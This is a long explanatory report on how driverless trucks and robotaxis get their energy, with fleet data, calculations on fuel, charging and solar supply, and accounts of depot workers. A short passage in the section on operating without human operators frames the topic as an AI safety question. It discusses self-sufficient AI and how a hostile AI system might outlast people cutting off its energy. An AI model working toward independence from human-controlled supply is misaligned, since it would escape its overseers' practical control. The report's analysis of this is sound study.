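# Charging, fuel supply and the energy dependence of driverless freight and robotaxis

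## How driverless vehicles get their energy, and why it matters who supplies it

A driverless vehicle operates with no one aboard who can drive it. Most of those on public roads are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers around cities. There are far fewer driverless freight trucks, which haul trailers between warehouses or sand to oil wells. People may still help a driverless vehicle over a data link, and may clean, inspect and load it in person.

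Removing the driver changes little about where a vehicle's energy comes from. Nearly all robotaxis run on batteries and draw on the public power grid through charging depots. Most driverless trucks burn diesel, which oil companies pump, refine and deliver. Both supply systems employ many people. Anyone who plans freight through a blackout or a strike needs to know whether a driverless operation could keep itself supplied without those workers. The question has also come up in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it.

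### From the power plant to the battery

Power is the rate at which energy flows. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy that one megawatt delivers in an hour. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is a thousandth of a megawatt-hour. A robotaxi's battery holds about 80 or 90 kWh. At full rate, a 100-kilowatt charger would fill it in a little under an hour, though in practice charging slows as the battery nears full. Ten such chargers running together draw 1 MW.

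The electricity that charges a robotaxi in Dallas might come from natural gas. A turbine burns the gas and spins a generator, and a transformer beside the plant raises the voltage to several hundred thousand volts to reduce the energy lost in transmission. Power equals voltage times current (P = VI), while the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current (I²R, where R is the wire's resistance). Ten times the voltage carries the same power with a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss. Near the city, a substation lowers the voltage, local lines carry the electricity to the depot, and a transformer there lowers it again to a few hundred volts. The charger converts the alternating current into the direct current that a battery accepts and sends it through a cable to the car. Perhaps 85 to 90 percent of the electricity that leaves the plant ends up in the car.

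The grid stores very little electricity, so control-room staff and automatic equipment have to keep generation matched to consumption from second to second. Large batteries and reservoirs now cover some hours of demand in some places, but a depot with no battery or generator of its own stops charging as soon as its supply line fails.

### From the oil well to the fuel tank

Diesel takes a longer and slower route to the vehicle, and it is stored at almost every stage. Crude oil is pumped from a well into nearby tanks, then travels by pipeline to a refinery. A furnace heats it to around 350 °C, and a tall column separates the vapours by boiling point. Diesel condenses in the middle of the range, and further units remove its sulphur. Another pipeline carries the finished fuel to a tank farm, a cluster of large tanks also called a storage terminal. ("Tank farm" avoids confusion with the terminals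 where driverless trucks start and end their runs.) There a driver loads about 8,000 gallons into a tanker truck, drives to the customer and empties the load through a hose into the site's own tank. A pump then moves the fuel through a nozzle into the vehicle. The last leg of diesel supply is therefore a road delivery, usually by diesel truck, and a person connects the hoses at both ends.

Diesel sites can store a lot of energy and deliver it quickly. A gallon of diesel holds roughly 40 kWh of heat, so a 10,000-gallon site tank holds about 400 MWh. An engine turns only about two-fifths of that heat into motion, but the tank still provides as much useful energy as around 2,000 full robotaxi batteries. A truck-stop nozzle that delivers 30 gallons a minute transfers energy at about 72 MW, some 700 times the rate of a 100-kilowatt charger. A truck leaves the pump after ten minutes with enough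 fuel for more than a thousand miles, while a robotaxi occupies its charging bay for most of an hour.

Diesel is easy to store, unlike electricity, but it has two weaknesses. Electric motors drive most pipeline pumps, much of the refinery and the pump behind the nozzle, so a blackout can leave a site unable to dispense the fuel in its tank unless it has a generator. Depots and truck stops also have no practical way to make their own diesel, whereas a robotaxi depot can fairly easily generate some electricity with solar panels on its roof.

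### Layers and time spans

Both chains have the same three parts. *Energy transfer* is getting energy into the vehicle by plugging in, pumping fuel, or swapping an empty battery pack for a charged one. *Site operation* is running the depot, where robotaxis charge and workers clean and inspect them, or the terminal, where trucks are inspected and fueled. It includes routine jobs such as moving a finished car out of a charging bay or resetting a charger that has tripped. *Upstream supply* is everything that produces the energy and brings it to the depot or the pump. Solar panels on a depot roof count as upstream supply because they produce energy, even though they are on the site.

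The layers differ in how long they can go without attention, so the length of the test matters as much as where in the chain it is applied. For hours or days, a fleet can run on the charge in its batteries and the fuel in its tanks. Over months, things break in routine ways and somebody has to fix them. Untreated diesel also starts to degrade and clog filters after about a year. Over years, the equipment wears out, and an operation then depends on factories as well as fuel.

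| | Hours to days | Months | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Energy transfer** | Connecting the plug or nozzle | Damaged connectors, torn cables, leaking hoses | New chargers, pumps and battery packs |
| **Site operation** | Cleaning, inspection, moving vehicles between bays | Tyres, brakes, sensors, water in the site tank | Replacement vehicles, new site tanks |
| **Upstream supply** | Balancing the grid, tanker deliveries | Storm damage, trees on power lines, worn valves | Transformers, turbines, refinery overhauls, new wells |

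New wells belong in the last column because steady diesel output requires steady drilling. An American shale well typically loses more than half of its flow in the first year. A solar panel loses well under one percent of its output a year and needs little beyond cleaning, though the inverter that converts its current tends to fail sooner than the panel does. An operation that looks independent over a week may therefore not look independent over a decade.

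### The fleets of late 2026

Most of the evidence about working fleets comes from robotaxis, because there are thousands of them. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American market, had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). Part of the $5 billion it had just borrowed will pay for the new vehicles. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

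Waymo carries riders in 14 cities, and in June 2026 it reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. Spread over its October fleet of 4,000 cars, that is about 1,000 miles per car per week, or a little over 140 a day. If the fleet was smaller in June, each car drove more. At that rate, an electric car with a range of 250 to 300 miles can run for a day or two at most before it needs to recharge.

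The Chinese company Pony.ai had 1,975 robotaxis on June 30, 2026, according to AutoTechInsight's *Pony.ai reports second-quarter robo-taxi revenue up 691.2% to $12.1 million* (2026). China Daily reported that Apollo Go, the search company Baidu's service, gave 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, or about 240,000 a week, though that figure is now a year old. Waymo's cars and nearly all Chinese robotaxis are battery-electric. Waymo's include the Hyundai Ioniq 5, which it is now testing with a specialist aboard.

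Driverless trucks are still few, and the exact number depends on whether trucks with an observer in the cab are counted. Aurora Innovation of Pittsburgh began commercial runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025 and had three trucks that July, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Begins Nighttime Autonomous Truck Service*. A year later its chief executive, Chris Urmson, told analysts that 25 trucks were operating. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that Paccar, the maker of Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, had asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs of its tractors soon after the launch, and in July 2026 still had no plan to remove them. Only "a handful" of the 25 were the newer International model, which Aurora buys and fits out without Paccar. The number of trucks running with an empty cab was therefore probably closer to a handful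 than to 25.

That may change quickly. The International trucks run with no one behind the wheel, and Aurora plans to deploy them across a network that had 10 driverless routes in the southern United States in July, as Lockridge reported in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (2026). Aurora (2026) expected to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year, and expected the firm that outfits them to reach an annual rate of 1,000 trucks in October. Volvo plans to start driverless runs with Aurora's system in early 2027.

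Kodiak AI has run trucks with nobody in the cab since December 2024, away from highways, in the Permian Basin oil field of Texas and New Mexico. By June 30, 2026, its system was in 35 trucks belonging to Atlas Energy Solutions, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). Atlas supplies the sand that drillers force into shale to hold its cracks open. These trucks therefore already help produce the oil that is refined into diesel, the fuel that trucks like them burn.

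Kodiak's trucks still carried an observer on the highway in September. The company planned to remove the observer before the end of 2026, once it had finished its safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe on a given route. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Lines Up Fleets for Driverless Trucking* (2026) reports that, by Kodiak's own measure, the safety case was 99 percent complete on October 30. Kodiak had also signed an agreement to equip 75 trucks for the carrier DTL Transport, but there was no public schedule.

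Diesel suits long-haul driverless trucks. A battery large enough for a long highway run weighs several tonnes, which reduces the cargo a truck can carry by the same amount. Kodiak's lane from Dallas to Houston is 219 miles, so a tractor with full tanks can cover it several times before refueling. A few driverless trucks run on batteries, mostly on short fixed routes. The Swedish company Einride operates electric trucks with no cab, and some mines and ports use electric haulers on closed sites.

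There is therefore more evidence about charging driverless electric cars than about fueling driverless diesel trucks. Thousands of the electric cars are in daily use, while the evidence on diesel trucks comes from a few dozen vehicles, most of them in Texas.

### What "without human operators" can mean

Driverless transport matters to AI safety because machines wear out. The computers that run an AI system need spare parts, and so do the power plants and cooling equipment that support them. These parts come from many places, and the vehicles that carry them need energy. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems and machines that could maintain and copy themselves if every human died. To do so, they would need transport that keeps running, among many other things.

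If people supply the energy for transport, they have some practical control over any system that relies on it. They can refuse to deliver the energy, and a system that harmed them would cut off its own supply. This restraint on the system disappears if the energy is supplied without human involvement.

Discussions of this subject often conflate two situations. If an AI system were hostile to people, they might deliberately close a valve or open a breaker, and it would run into trouble within hours or days as its stores ran down. An AI system that had outlived people would face no sabotage, but it would also have no repair crews or parts suppliers, and its problems would build up over months and years. Large fuel tanks would help a good deal in the first situation but much less in the second, because nobody would refill them.

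The phrase "without human operators" is equally vague. It can mean that nobody stands at the vehicle because a robot arm inserts the plug, though staff work elsewhere in the building. It can mean that nobody is on the site, although technicians visit when something breaks and someone in a distant control room watches the screens. Or it can mean that nobody works anywhere in the chain from the gas field or oil well to the plug or nozzle, which self-sufficiency would require. A company that demonstrates an automatic charger shows only that the energy transfer can be automated. The charger still depends on a utility's line crews and on the people who keep the power plants running.

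## Calculations: how much energy a driverless fleet needs, and what could supply it on site

A fleet's energy demand depends on how far it drives and how much energy it uses per mile. If 50 heavy driverless trucks each drive 20 hours a day at an average of 50 mph, each truck covers 1,000 miles a day and the fleet covers 50,000.

At 7 miles per gallon, a diesel truck burns 143 gallons a day on this schedule. The fleet burns about 7,140 gallons, so it needs a tanker delivery roughly once a day. At 2 kWh per mile, an electric truck uses 2 MWh a day and the fleet uses 100 MWh. Spread evenly over 24 hours, that is a draw of about 4.2 MW.

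### Checking the inputs

The diesel figure is slightly pessimistic. American fleets averaged 7.43 miles per gallon in 2025, according to the yearly American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI) survey, reported in Overdrive's *Trucking's 2025 operating costs hit all-time high*. At that rate the fleet burns about 6,730 gallons a day. Tankers may also carry a little more than 8,000 gallons. *The Fuel and Petrochemical Supply Chains*, from the American refiners' trade association AFPM, counts more than 200 billion gallons and 22 million truck trips for 2017, or about 9,000 gallons a trip. One load would then last the fleet about 30 hours.

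Most published road results for electricity use come from one model, the Tesla Semi, with human drivers. Cannon's *ABF Freight* reports 1.55 kWh per mile over a three-week test of 4,494 miles. Electrek's *Tesla Semi efficiency improves in real world trucking test* (2025) gives 1.6 kWh per mile for Tesla's own fleet and 1.72 for the logistics company DHL. In a Texas trial by Mone Transport, the truck used just over 1 kWh per kilometre, or a little over 1.6 per mile, according to The Driven's *Tesla Semi trial by logistics giant achieves 1 kWh per km consumption* (2026). The carrier RoadOne reported the highest figure, 1.9 kWh per mile, in EVXL's *Tesla Semi Efficiency Data Proves Doubters Wrong as RoadOne Plans 10-Truck Fleet* (2026).

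Two kWh per mile therefore looks cautious, but heavy loads and cold weather use up the margin. In Öko-Institut's *Real-world data analysis of battery electric trucks operating in Germany*, trucks weighing 11 to 18 tonnes used 0.96 kWh per kilometre (1.54 per mile) at around 20 °C. Consumption rose by about 0.18 kWh per kilometre for each additional 10 tonnes and by about 0.13 for each 10 °C drop in temperature. Extrapolating to a fully loaded American truck of 36 tonnes gives roughly 2.2 kWh per mile in mild weather and 2.6 at freezing. Trucks drive some of their miles empty or lightly loaded, so 2 kWh per mile is a fair average outside winter.

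The schedule is the most ambitious input. Aurora and the sand hauler Detmar Logistics planned to run driverless trucks for up to 20 hours a day, according to JPT's *Automated Sand Hauling in the Permian Ready for Public Roads*, but part of that time probably goes on loading and unloading. An ordinary American truck covered 85,991 miles in 2025, or 236 a day, according to ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026). Dividing that report's hourly cost by its cost per mile, for carriers that combine many customers' small shipments, gives an average speed of about 46 mph.

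A driverless truck could nonetheless cover about a thousand miles a day in theory. Sandvig (2026), in *Unlocking Efficiency in Electric Freight*, simulated electric trucks on the 540 km route between Stockholm and Helsingborg. In 14 days, a truck made 9 round trips with a driver and 18.5 to 22.5 without one, or 890 to 1,080 miles a day for the driverless truck. The simulation is deterministic, so it includes no chance events. If the 50 trucks drove only the ordinary 236 miles a day, they would need about 1,600 gallons of fuel or 24 MWh a day, and a tanker load would last five days.

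### Charging in four idle hours

A truck that drives for 20 hours a day has four hours left to take on 2 MWh, so it must charge at an average of 500 kW. Tesla's *Semi* page lists a charging rate of 800 kW for the European version, and The Driven (2025) reported that the company would offer 1.2 MW. The average over a whole charge is lower than these rates, but 500 kW is plausible.

The truck has to spread its four hours of charging across the day. Tesla's stated range of 550 km at 1.0 kWh per kilometre implies a usable battery of about 550 kWh. At 2 kWh per mile, that lasts 275 miles, or five and a half hours of driving, so the truck has to stop for about an hour nearly four times a day, wherever it is. A run the length of Dallas to Houston would fit within one charge, but the operator would need chargers at both ends and would have to divide any on-site supply between them. The rest of this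 example assumes that the supply is all at one site.

If all 50 trucks charged during the same four hours, they would draw 25 MW. Spreading the charging evenly over 24 hours would keep the draw near 4.2 MW, with eight or nine trucks charging at any moment. Diesel would be far less demanding on the site, since a single nozzle pumping 30 gallons a minute could fill the whole fleet in four hours.

Such heavy use also wears out batteries. Wiskich (2025), in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, a cost model of trucking between Sydney and Melbourne, assumes that a truck battery lasts 2,000 charging cycles and also tests 3,000. At 3.6 cycles a day, a battery would last 18 months under the first assumption and a little over two years under the second. A fleet that made all its own electricity would still need a steady supply of new batteries.

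Battery swapping shortens the stop but doesn't reduce the energy a truck needs. The Chinese battery maker CATL sells a system that automatically swaps standard 171 kWh blocks from beneath the truck. Three blocks hold 513 kWh, so each truck would need about four swaps a day and the fleet nearly 200. Some of the waiting packs could charge when power is plentiful. *Designing battery swapping and charging networks for electric freight transport* (2026) recommends placing the swap points near freight customers and the large chargers where the grid has spare capacity. Hauling the packs between the two also takes energy.

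### How long stored diesel lasts

Most large American trucks have one or two tanks of 120 to 150 gallons, according to FreightWaves' *How many gallons does it take to fill up a big rig?*. On the example's schedule, a truck with one small tank runs out of fuel in about 20 hours, and a truck with two large ones in about two days. A 10,000-gallon site tank would keep the whole fleet running for another 34 hours. To last 30 days without a delivery, the site would need about 214,000 gallons, or 27 tanker loads.

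For longer periods, the age of the fuel matters as well as the size of the tank. The hydrogen treatment that removes sulphur from diesel tends to destroy its natural antioxidants. Oxygen then reacts with the fuel and forms gums that clog filters. *Fuel degradation*, published by the filter maker Donaldson, puts the shelf life of untreated diesel at less than a year and sometimes only two months. Savannah River Nuclear Solutions' *Diesel Fuel Long Term Storage and Treatment* (2009), a guide for keeping backup generators reliable, gives an expected life of about four months for low-sulphur diesel with 5 percent biodiesel and no additives.

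Stored diesel lasts longer with good care. Bell Performance's *How long does diesel fuel last in a storage tank* estimates 18 to 24 months in good conditions and 12 to 18 months in poorer ones. The company sells fuel additives, and its estimate assumes that someone actively manages the fuel.

Diesel's storage life limits a stockpile meant to outlast a long interruption, but it doesn't affect a site that empties its tank every day or two. A four-month supply for the 50 trucks is about 860,000 gallons, and if untreated, the last of it would be near the end of its storage life when the trucks burned it. Even well-kept diesel lasts at most about two years, and a two-year supply is 5.2 million gallons.

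### Solar panels and batteries for the trucks

An electric fleet can replace some of its energy on site. A solar panel's *capacity factor* is its average output as a share of its rated output, counting nights and clouds. The capacity that a fleet needs is:

solar capacity (MW) = daily energy (MWh) ÷ (24 × capacity factor)

A solar farm in a sunny part of Texas might have a capacity factor of 25 percent over the year. The fleet then needs 100 ÷ (24 × 0.25), or about 17 MW of panels. At 6 acres per megawatt, a typical figure for a large solar farm, they cover 100 acres.

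An array of that size would fall short every winter. The days are shorter and the sun is lower, so the capacity factor might drop to 15 percent. The trucks also use more energy in the cold. Based on the German figures, they need about 0.4 kWh more per mile at freezing than at 20 °C, which raises the fleet's demand from 100 to about 121 MWh a day. The table applies the formula to round capacity factors.

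| Conditions | Capacity factor | Daily energy | Solar capacity | Land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny site, yearly average | 25% | 100 MWh | 17 MW | 100 acres |
| Sunny site, mild midwinter | 15% | 100 MWh | 28 MW | 170 acres |
| Sunny site, freezing midwinter | 15% | 121 MWh | 34 MW | 200 acres |
| Cloudy northern site, freezing midwinter | 5% | 121 MWh | 101 MW | 600 acres |

The fleet needs six times as much solar capacity in the last case as in the first. An operator in the north would do better to add wind turbines, which often produce more in winter, or to keep a grid connection. Large sites with their own supply are most practical where land is cheap. In Western Australia, for example, the miner Fortescue is building an off-grid system of solar, wind and batteries.

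If the trucks take turns charging around the clock, they draw 4.2 MW, so the site needs close to 60 MWh of storage to supply them through a winter night of about 14 hours. That takes 12 standard 20-foot battery containers, which now hold about 5 MWh each, plus one or two more to cover losses.

Covering cloudy spells takes much more storage. Suppose the panels produce a fifth of their usual winter output for three days. The shortfall is 80 MWh a day, or 240 MWh in total, which takes 48 battery containers to cover. Three days of diesel for the same fleet would fit in two and a half containers of the same size.

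The batteries then have to recharge, but a 28 MW array produces only enough to run the fleet on an average day in a mild winter. Recovering 240 MWh over the next six days takes another 40 MWh a day, which requires about 39 MW of panels in total, on some 230 acres. If a second cloudy spell arrives within those six days, the fleet starts it with partly empty batteries.

A diesel generator could cover the gap, but the site would again depend on tanker deliveries. A generator that turns 40% of the fuel's heat into electricity produces about 16 kWh per gallon, so it would burn 6,250 gallons to produce 100 MWh, nearly as much as the diesel trucks would burn. The operator could instead drive less. On a day when the panels deliver a fifth of the required energy, about ten of the 50 trucks can run. Customers might object to the reduced service, even if an operator with no outside supply might accept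 it.

### The same sums for a robotaxi depot

Cars use much less energy. Su and Kockelman (2026), in *Dynamic Smart Charging Through Integrated Agent-based Simulation and Optimization Modeling*, assume 0.248 kWh per mile and find that a busy robotaxi drives about 270 miles a day. Their consumption figure looks low, because they also give a 90 kWh battery a range of about 300 miles, which implies 0.30 kWh per mile. The Jaguar I-PACE, which Waymo uses, has a range of about 250 miles, which implies about 0.36 kWh per mile with a battery of that size. Koenig, in *AI on wheels*, says sensors and computers use 20 to 30 percent of the vehicle's energy in cars that combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

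At 0.30 kWh per mile, a car that drives 270 miles a day uses 81 kWh, and a depot with 200 such cars needs about 16 MWh a day. That averages only 0.7 MW over 24 hours, but a developer quoted in Axios' *What's next in robotaxis* says a depot needs 4 to 12 MW, which would let many cars charge quickly at once.

By the same formula, the depot needs 2.7 MW of solar panels (16 acres) at a capacity factor of 25 percent, or 4.5 MW (27 acres) at 15 percent. A two-acre roof has room for roughly 1 MW, which in winter would cover a little over a fifth of the demand. Storage is less of an obstacle, since two battery containers would cover a winter night and eight would cover three cloudy days. A robotaxi depot could therefore supply itself with a small solar farm beside it, but a depot in a dense city is unlikely to have the land.

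### What modelling studies find about load and scheduling

Averages don't show when vehicles charge. Su and Kockelman simulated 15,000 driverless electric cars in the six counties around Austin, Texas, along with the region's travellers and traffic. At the consumption the study assumed, the fleet uses about 1,000 MWh a day, ten times as much as the 50 trucks.

The baseline schedule charges cars when few passengers want them, regardless of electricity prices. For each time step, the model multiplies the energy charged by a measure of how busy the fleet is, then selects the schedule with the lowest total. It treats chargers as unavailable overnight because no staff are there to plug the cars in. As a result, no car charges before 6 a.m., and 35 percent of the day's charging happens between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. Charging averages about 88 MW over those four hours, just under 3 percent of the record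 peak demand on Austin's city utility. This timing also suits solar power, which is most plentiful around midday.

Compared with charging that already avoids busy hours, smart charging that also responds to electricity prices and the state of the grid raised the operator's profit by only about 2 percent, or $4 per car per day. Electricity bills barely changed, and most of the gain came from better passenger service. Allowing the cars to sell power back to the grid added at most another $5, before subtracting the cost of two-way chargers. The gains over charging that ignores busy hours would be larger.

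Under three of the five price patterns, the smart schedules place about 8 percent of charging between midnight and 2 a.m., hours that the baseline excludes for lack of staff. Part of the 2 percent may therefore depend on having a person or machine to plug in cars at night.

Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao (2026), in *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge*, found much more value in deciding which cars to recall and when. They calculate that a robotaxi in constant use can empty a 250-mile battery in about six hours. Their model treats the fleet as a continuous flow of cars between neighbourhoods and a depot. The best policy sets a battery threshold for each neighbourhood, below which cars return to charge.

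In a case study based on New York trip records from 2025, this policy earned at least 10.5 percent more than one that largely ignored battery levels. Simple rules achieved more than 80 percent of that gain. The two studies' percentages have different baselines, so they are not directly comparable, but in both studies scheduling helps mainly by keeping cars available to passengers.

Operators may also want to limit peak load and battery wear. *Managing Charging Induced Grid Stress and Battery Degradation in Electric Taxi Fleets* (Yuhas, Ahir and colleagues, 2025) simulated a taxi fleet over five years with New York trip data. It used reinforcement learning, in which software improves a policy by trial and error, to choose when and how fast to charge. The learned policy produced more revenue, less battery wear and a lower peak load than a common rule of thumb that keeps batteries between 20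 and 80 percent full.

Trucks can save a lot of energy by driving more slowly. In Wiskich's model, the power needed to overcome air resistance rises with the cube of speed, but a faster truck covers each kilometre in less time, so the energy used against air resistance per kilometre rises with the square. Slowing from 100 to 86 km/h cuts that energy by about a quarter. A human driver's wages make the extra hours expensive. A driverless truck avoids that cost, and its best speed in the model is under 86 km/h. At that speed it can carry a smaller battery or stop to charge less often. Wiskich estimates that driverless operation helps battery trucks compete with diesel about as much as a fall of A$50 per kWh in battery prices. Almost all of that advantage disappears if the trucks keep to the speeds that suit a human driver.

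Fleet growth could make local load a bigger problem than any of these models suggest. Koenig projects that the United States will have 116,000 driverless electric vehicles by 2030, up from about 2,500 when he wrote, and that their electricity use will rise 30-fold. The fleet would use a small fraction of national electricity, but the demand would be concentrated at a few urban depots. He expects operators to reduce the peaks by combining fast chargers with slower, cheaper ones.

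### The repair work missing from the models

These models include energy use in detail but largely leave out breakdowns. In Afèche and colleagues' model, a car is always carrying a passenger, repositioning, idling, charging or parked, and it never breaks down. In Yuhas and colleagues' simulator, a car that runs out of charge is out of service for 24 hours and then reappears at its depot with a full battery, without needing a tow. Wiskich includes maintenance as a cost per kilometre, with no limit on how much the operator can buy.

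Conventional trucks average 22,372 miles between unscheduled repairs, according to Shchedrina's *Look at downtime, breakdowns, inventory turnover for maintenance benchmarking*. The 50-truck fleet covers that distance in less than 11 hours, so at that rate it would need two or three unscheduled repairs a day. Electric trucks have fewer moving parts and may need fewer repairs, but they still have tyres, brakes and suspension, and driverless trucks add sensors that must stay clean and correctly aligned.

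The fleets in the same survey averaged 1.7 maintenance stoppages of 12 hours or more per truck per month. At that rate, at least one or two of the 50 trucks would be out of service at any time. If stoppages rose in proportion to mileage, about six trucks would be out of service. Stoppages this long would not fit into the four idle hours a day in the example, so the operator would need spare trucks as well as mechanics.

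ATRI puts the cost of repair and maintenance at 21.5 cents a mile in 2025, excluding tyres. For the example fleet, that comes to about $10,750 a day. If half of that went on labour at $100 an hour, the fleet would need around 54 hours of skilled work a day, or seven mechanics on eight-hour shifts. These mechanics would be hard to find. ATRI (2025) found that 65.5 percent of truck repair shops were short of staff, with an average of 19.3 percent of positions unfilled. Most new technicians arrived without formal training and needed an average of 357 hours of training.

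## Observation: who charges and fuels the fleets now on the road

The workforce around a driverless fleet includes more than mechanics. At Waymo's depots, contractors plug in the parked cars to charge them, and Tesla's staff do the same for its robotaxis in Austin. It is harder to establish who fuels driverless trucks, because their operators explain where the trucks refuel but not who refuels them.

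The evidence comes from depot tours, job adverts, company statements and one worker's interview. These sources can show what people do at these sites today, but not whether a person has to do it, because companies also leave work to people when a machine would cost more or isn't ready. One depot job has already been automated. Waymo used to pay people to drive its cars around its San Francisco lot, but by the spring of 2024 the cars were driving themselves to an open charger, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo's investments in San Francisco may be paying off*.

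### A robotaxi's visit to the depot

That lot is on Toland Street, in an industrial part of south-eastern San Francisco. In 2024 it had 19 charging stations, each able to charge two cars at once. It is Waymo's largest depot, and workers there service hundreds of cars a day, according to Business Insider's *Take a look inside Waymo's largest robotaxi depot* (2026). When Business Insider toured the depot in February, Waymo had nearly 1,000 robotaxis in the Bay Area and several depots to service them.

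The car drives itself in from the street, pulls up at a free charger and displays a symbol on the lidar dome on its roof. A low-battery icon means that workers need to plug the car in, and a yellow thunderbolt means that it is charging. Before Waymo added the symbols, it was very hard to find one car among the rows of white Jaguars, a spokesperson told Business Insider.

A worker employed by the transport company Transdev or another contractor then connects the cable. Reist (2026) interviewed one of these workers, who had worked at depots across the city, for *Cleaning Up Poop*. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) presents the routine the worker described.

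While the car charges, the handler cleans its sensors and looks for faults. A work phone lists the problems the car has logged and lets the handler stop the spinning lidar to inspect it. The usual remedy for a technical fault is to switch the car off for 30 minutes. The handler also copies the car's recorded data to external storage and checks that any software update has downloaded.

When this is done, the handler puts the car back into automatic mode and it leaves to pick up passengers. Sometimes it doesn't move. One fault is called "move the vehicle", and rolling the car forward a few centimetres fixes it.

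Dirty cabins go to a dedicated cleaner, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*. The handlers earn $29 an hour after a week of training and find out two hours before a shift which depot they will work at. Mechanics handle the heavier repairs. The worker said the mechanics are Waymo's own employees and have a separate workshop, but Business Insider saw a garage on the Toland Street site where staff replace brakes, fluids and lidars. Both accounts can be right if only the larger depots have a garage.

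Reist's magazine is openly hostile to Waymo and relied on one anonymous worker, while Business Insider visited on a guided tour and could not photograph anyone servicing a car. But both report that people plug in, clean and check the cars. The car rental company Hertz lists much the same duties in a job advert, *Autonomous Vehicle Depot Operator*, and adds checking tyre pressures and fluid levels. Hertz also expects staff to move cars between the charging, cleaning and inspection areas, which Waymo's cars mostly do themselves.

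Cars entering a depot from different directions sometimes meet cars trying to leave, and each one stops to wait for the others. The worker described jams of fifty cars, with passers-by shouting at the staff. Cars at the back of a jam can't reach a charger until someone clears it. Company policy discourages handlers from stepping in, so that the software can learn to resolve the problem. Moving a car by hand is also slow, because the handler has to climb in, press several buttons to disengage the automatic system and enter a reason, and, if the Wi-Fi is weak, link a phone directly to the car.

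Plugging in the cars takes up little of this labour, although most of the fleet would run out of charge within a day or two if nobody did it. If each of Waymo's 4,000 cars charges once a day, and a worker spends three minutes walking to it, plugging it in and later unplugging it, the work comes to 200 hours a day, or 25 eight-hour shifts spread over 14 cities. Cleaning, checks and repairs must account for most of the rest. A machine that only inserted the plug would therefore save Waymo little in wages, which may be one reason people still do it.

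Waymo wants to automate more of the depot. In May 2026 it was recruiting a *Machine Learning Engineer, Depot Automation* (Waymo, 2026).

### Tesla's night shift in Austin

Tesla's driverless service is far smaller than Waymo's. More than a year after its launch in Austin, it had only a couple of dozen Model Ys running without a human monitor, according to Electrek, while Waymo was giving half a million paid rides a week.

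Tesla has mostly done without its own depots and sends its robotaxis to Superchargers, its public fast-charging stations. The trip planner that guides customers' cars to a charger also dispatches the robotaxis. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla is building Superchargers only its robotaxis can use* that the cars drive into the station by themselves, but an operator plugs them in at night. Max de Zegher, who heads Tesla's North American charging business, called this arrangement temporary but did not explain how the cars would later connect themselves.

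In their simulation of Austin, Su and Kockelman ruled out overnight charging because of a lack of staff. Tesla does charge vehicles overnight there, but it has to pay someone to be present.

凤凰网's *特斯拉拟用Optimus为Robotaxi充电，终极目标无线充电* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, describes a video of employees at an Austin Supercharger plugging in Model Ys and Cybercabs, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxis, as they arrive. When a car stops too far from the charger, an employee moves it closer. A machine that took over the cable would need either a longer reach or cars that park closer to the charger.

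The Cybercab depends on these stations more than the Model Y does. It can't use the slower chargers in garages and car parks because it can't take alternating current, so for now it can charge only at Superchargers. Tesla intends to build stations reserved for robotaxis where demand is high and land is cheap, and hopes to replace the staff there with humanoid robots and later with wireless chargers.

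### Cars that run flat on the road

A robotaxi that runs out of charge away from a depot can't drive to a plug, so someone has to fetch it. The Washington Post found in December 2025 that some of Waymo's cars run out of charge before they reach a charger, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*.

Waymo hires tow-truck drivers through an app called Honk, usually for $60 to $80 a job. The cars have all-wheel drive, so they have to travel on a flatbed, which normally costs a good deal more. Drivers don't receive the exact location, and one operator reported spending between ten minutes and an hour looking for each car. Some of the tows followed a power cut in San Francisco that stranded Waymos in the road for reasons other than flat batteries.

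Some Waymo robotaxis ran out of charge in San Francisco on July 4, 2026. Crowds had gathered near the Golden Gate Bridge for the fireworks, the bridge was closed, and dozens of Waymos got stuck in the traffic afterwards (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Waymo said some cars drove off once the roads cleared, but others drained their batteries while idling and crews towed them away (The Next Web, *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4*, 2026). The cars with dead batteries blocked the traffic behind them.

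A few hours of idling shouldn't empty a full battery. If sensors and computers take Koenig's 20 to 30 percent of the energy, a car that uses 0.36 kWh per mile at 20 mph needs about 1.4 to 2.2 kW for them, or at most a tenth of the battery over four hours. Air conditioning would use more, but the cars that went flat had probably entered the jam with little charge left. Waymo could call its cars back to charge earlier, as in the battery thresholds that Afèche and colleagues modelled. This would leave them more charge for long jams, but fewer cars would be on the road on an ordinary night.

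Remote staff can't recharge a battery, and they could do little else for these cars. Many people in the area lost phone service that evening, and a car with no data link can't receive remote help. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless vehicles, told ABC7 San Francisco that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 stuck cars at once. Guillaud reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, has since urged Congress to require operators to share the locations of stuck cars and prove in tests that they can cope with large crowds.

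### Finding power and land

Each new depot also needs a strong grid connection on a site close to passengers. Brett Hauser, chief executive of the depot developer Voltera, estimates that a depot needs 4 to 12 MW. He told Axios that this much power is hard to find in the middle of a city. Voltera has built ten sites totaling 40 MW, averaging 4 MW each, which is the bottom of his range.

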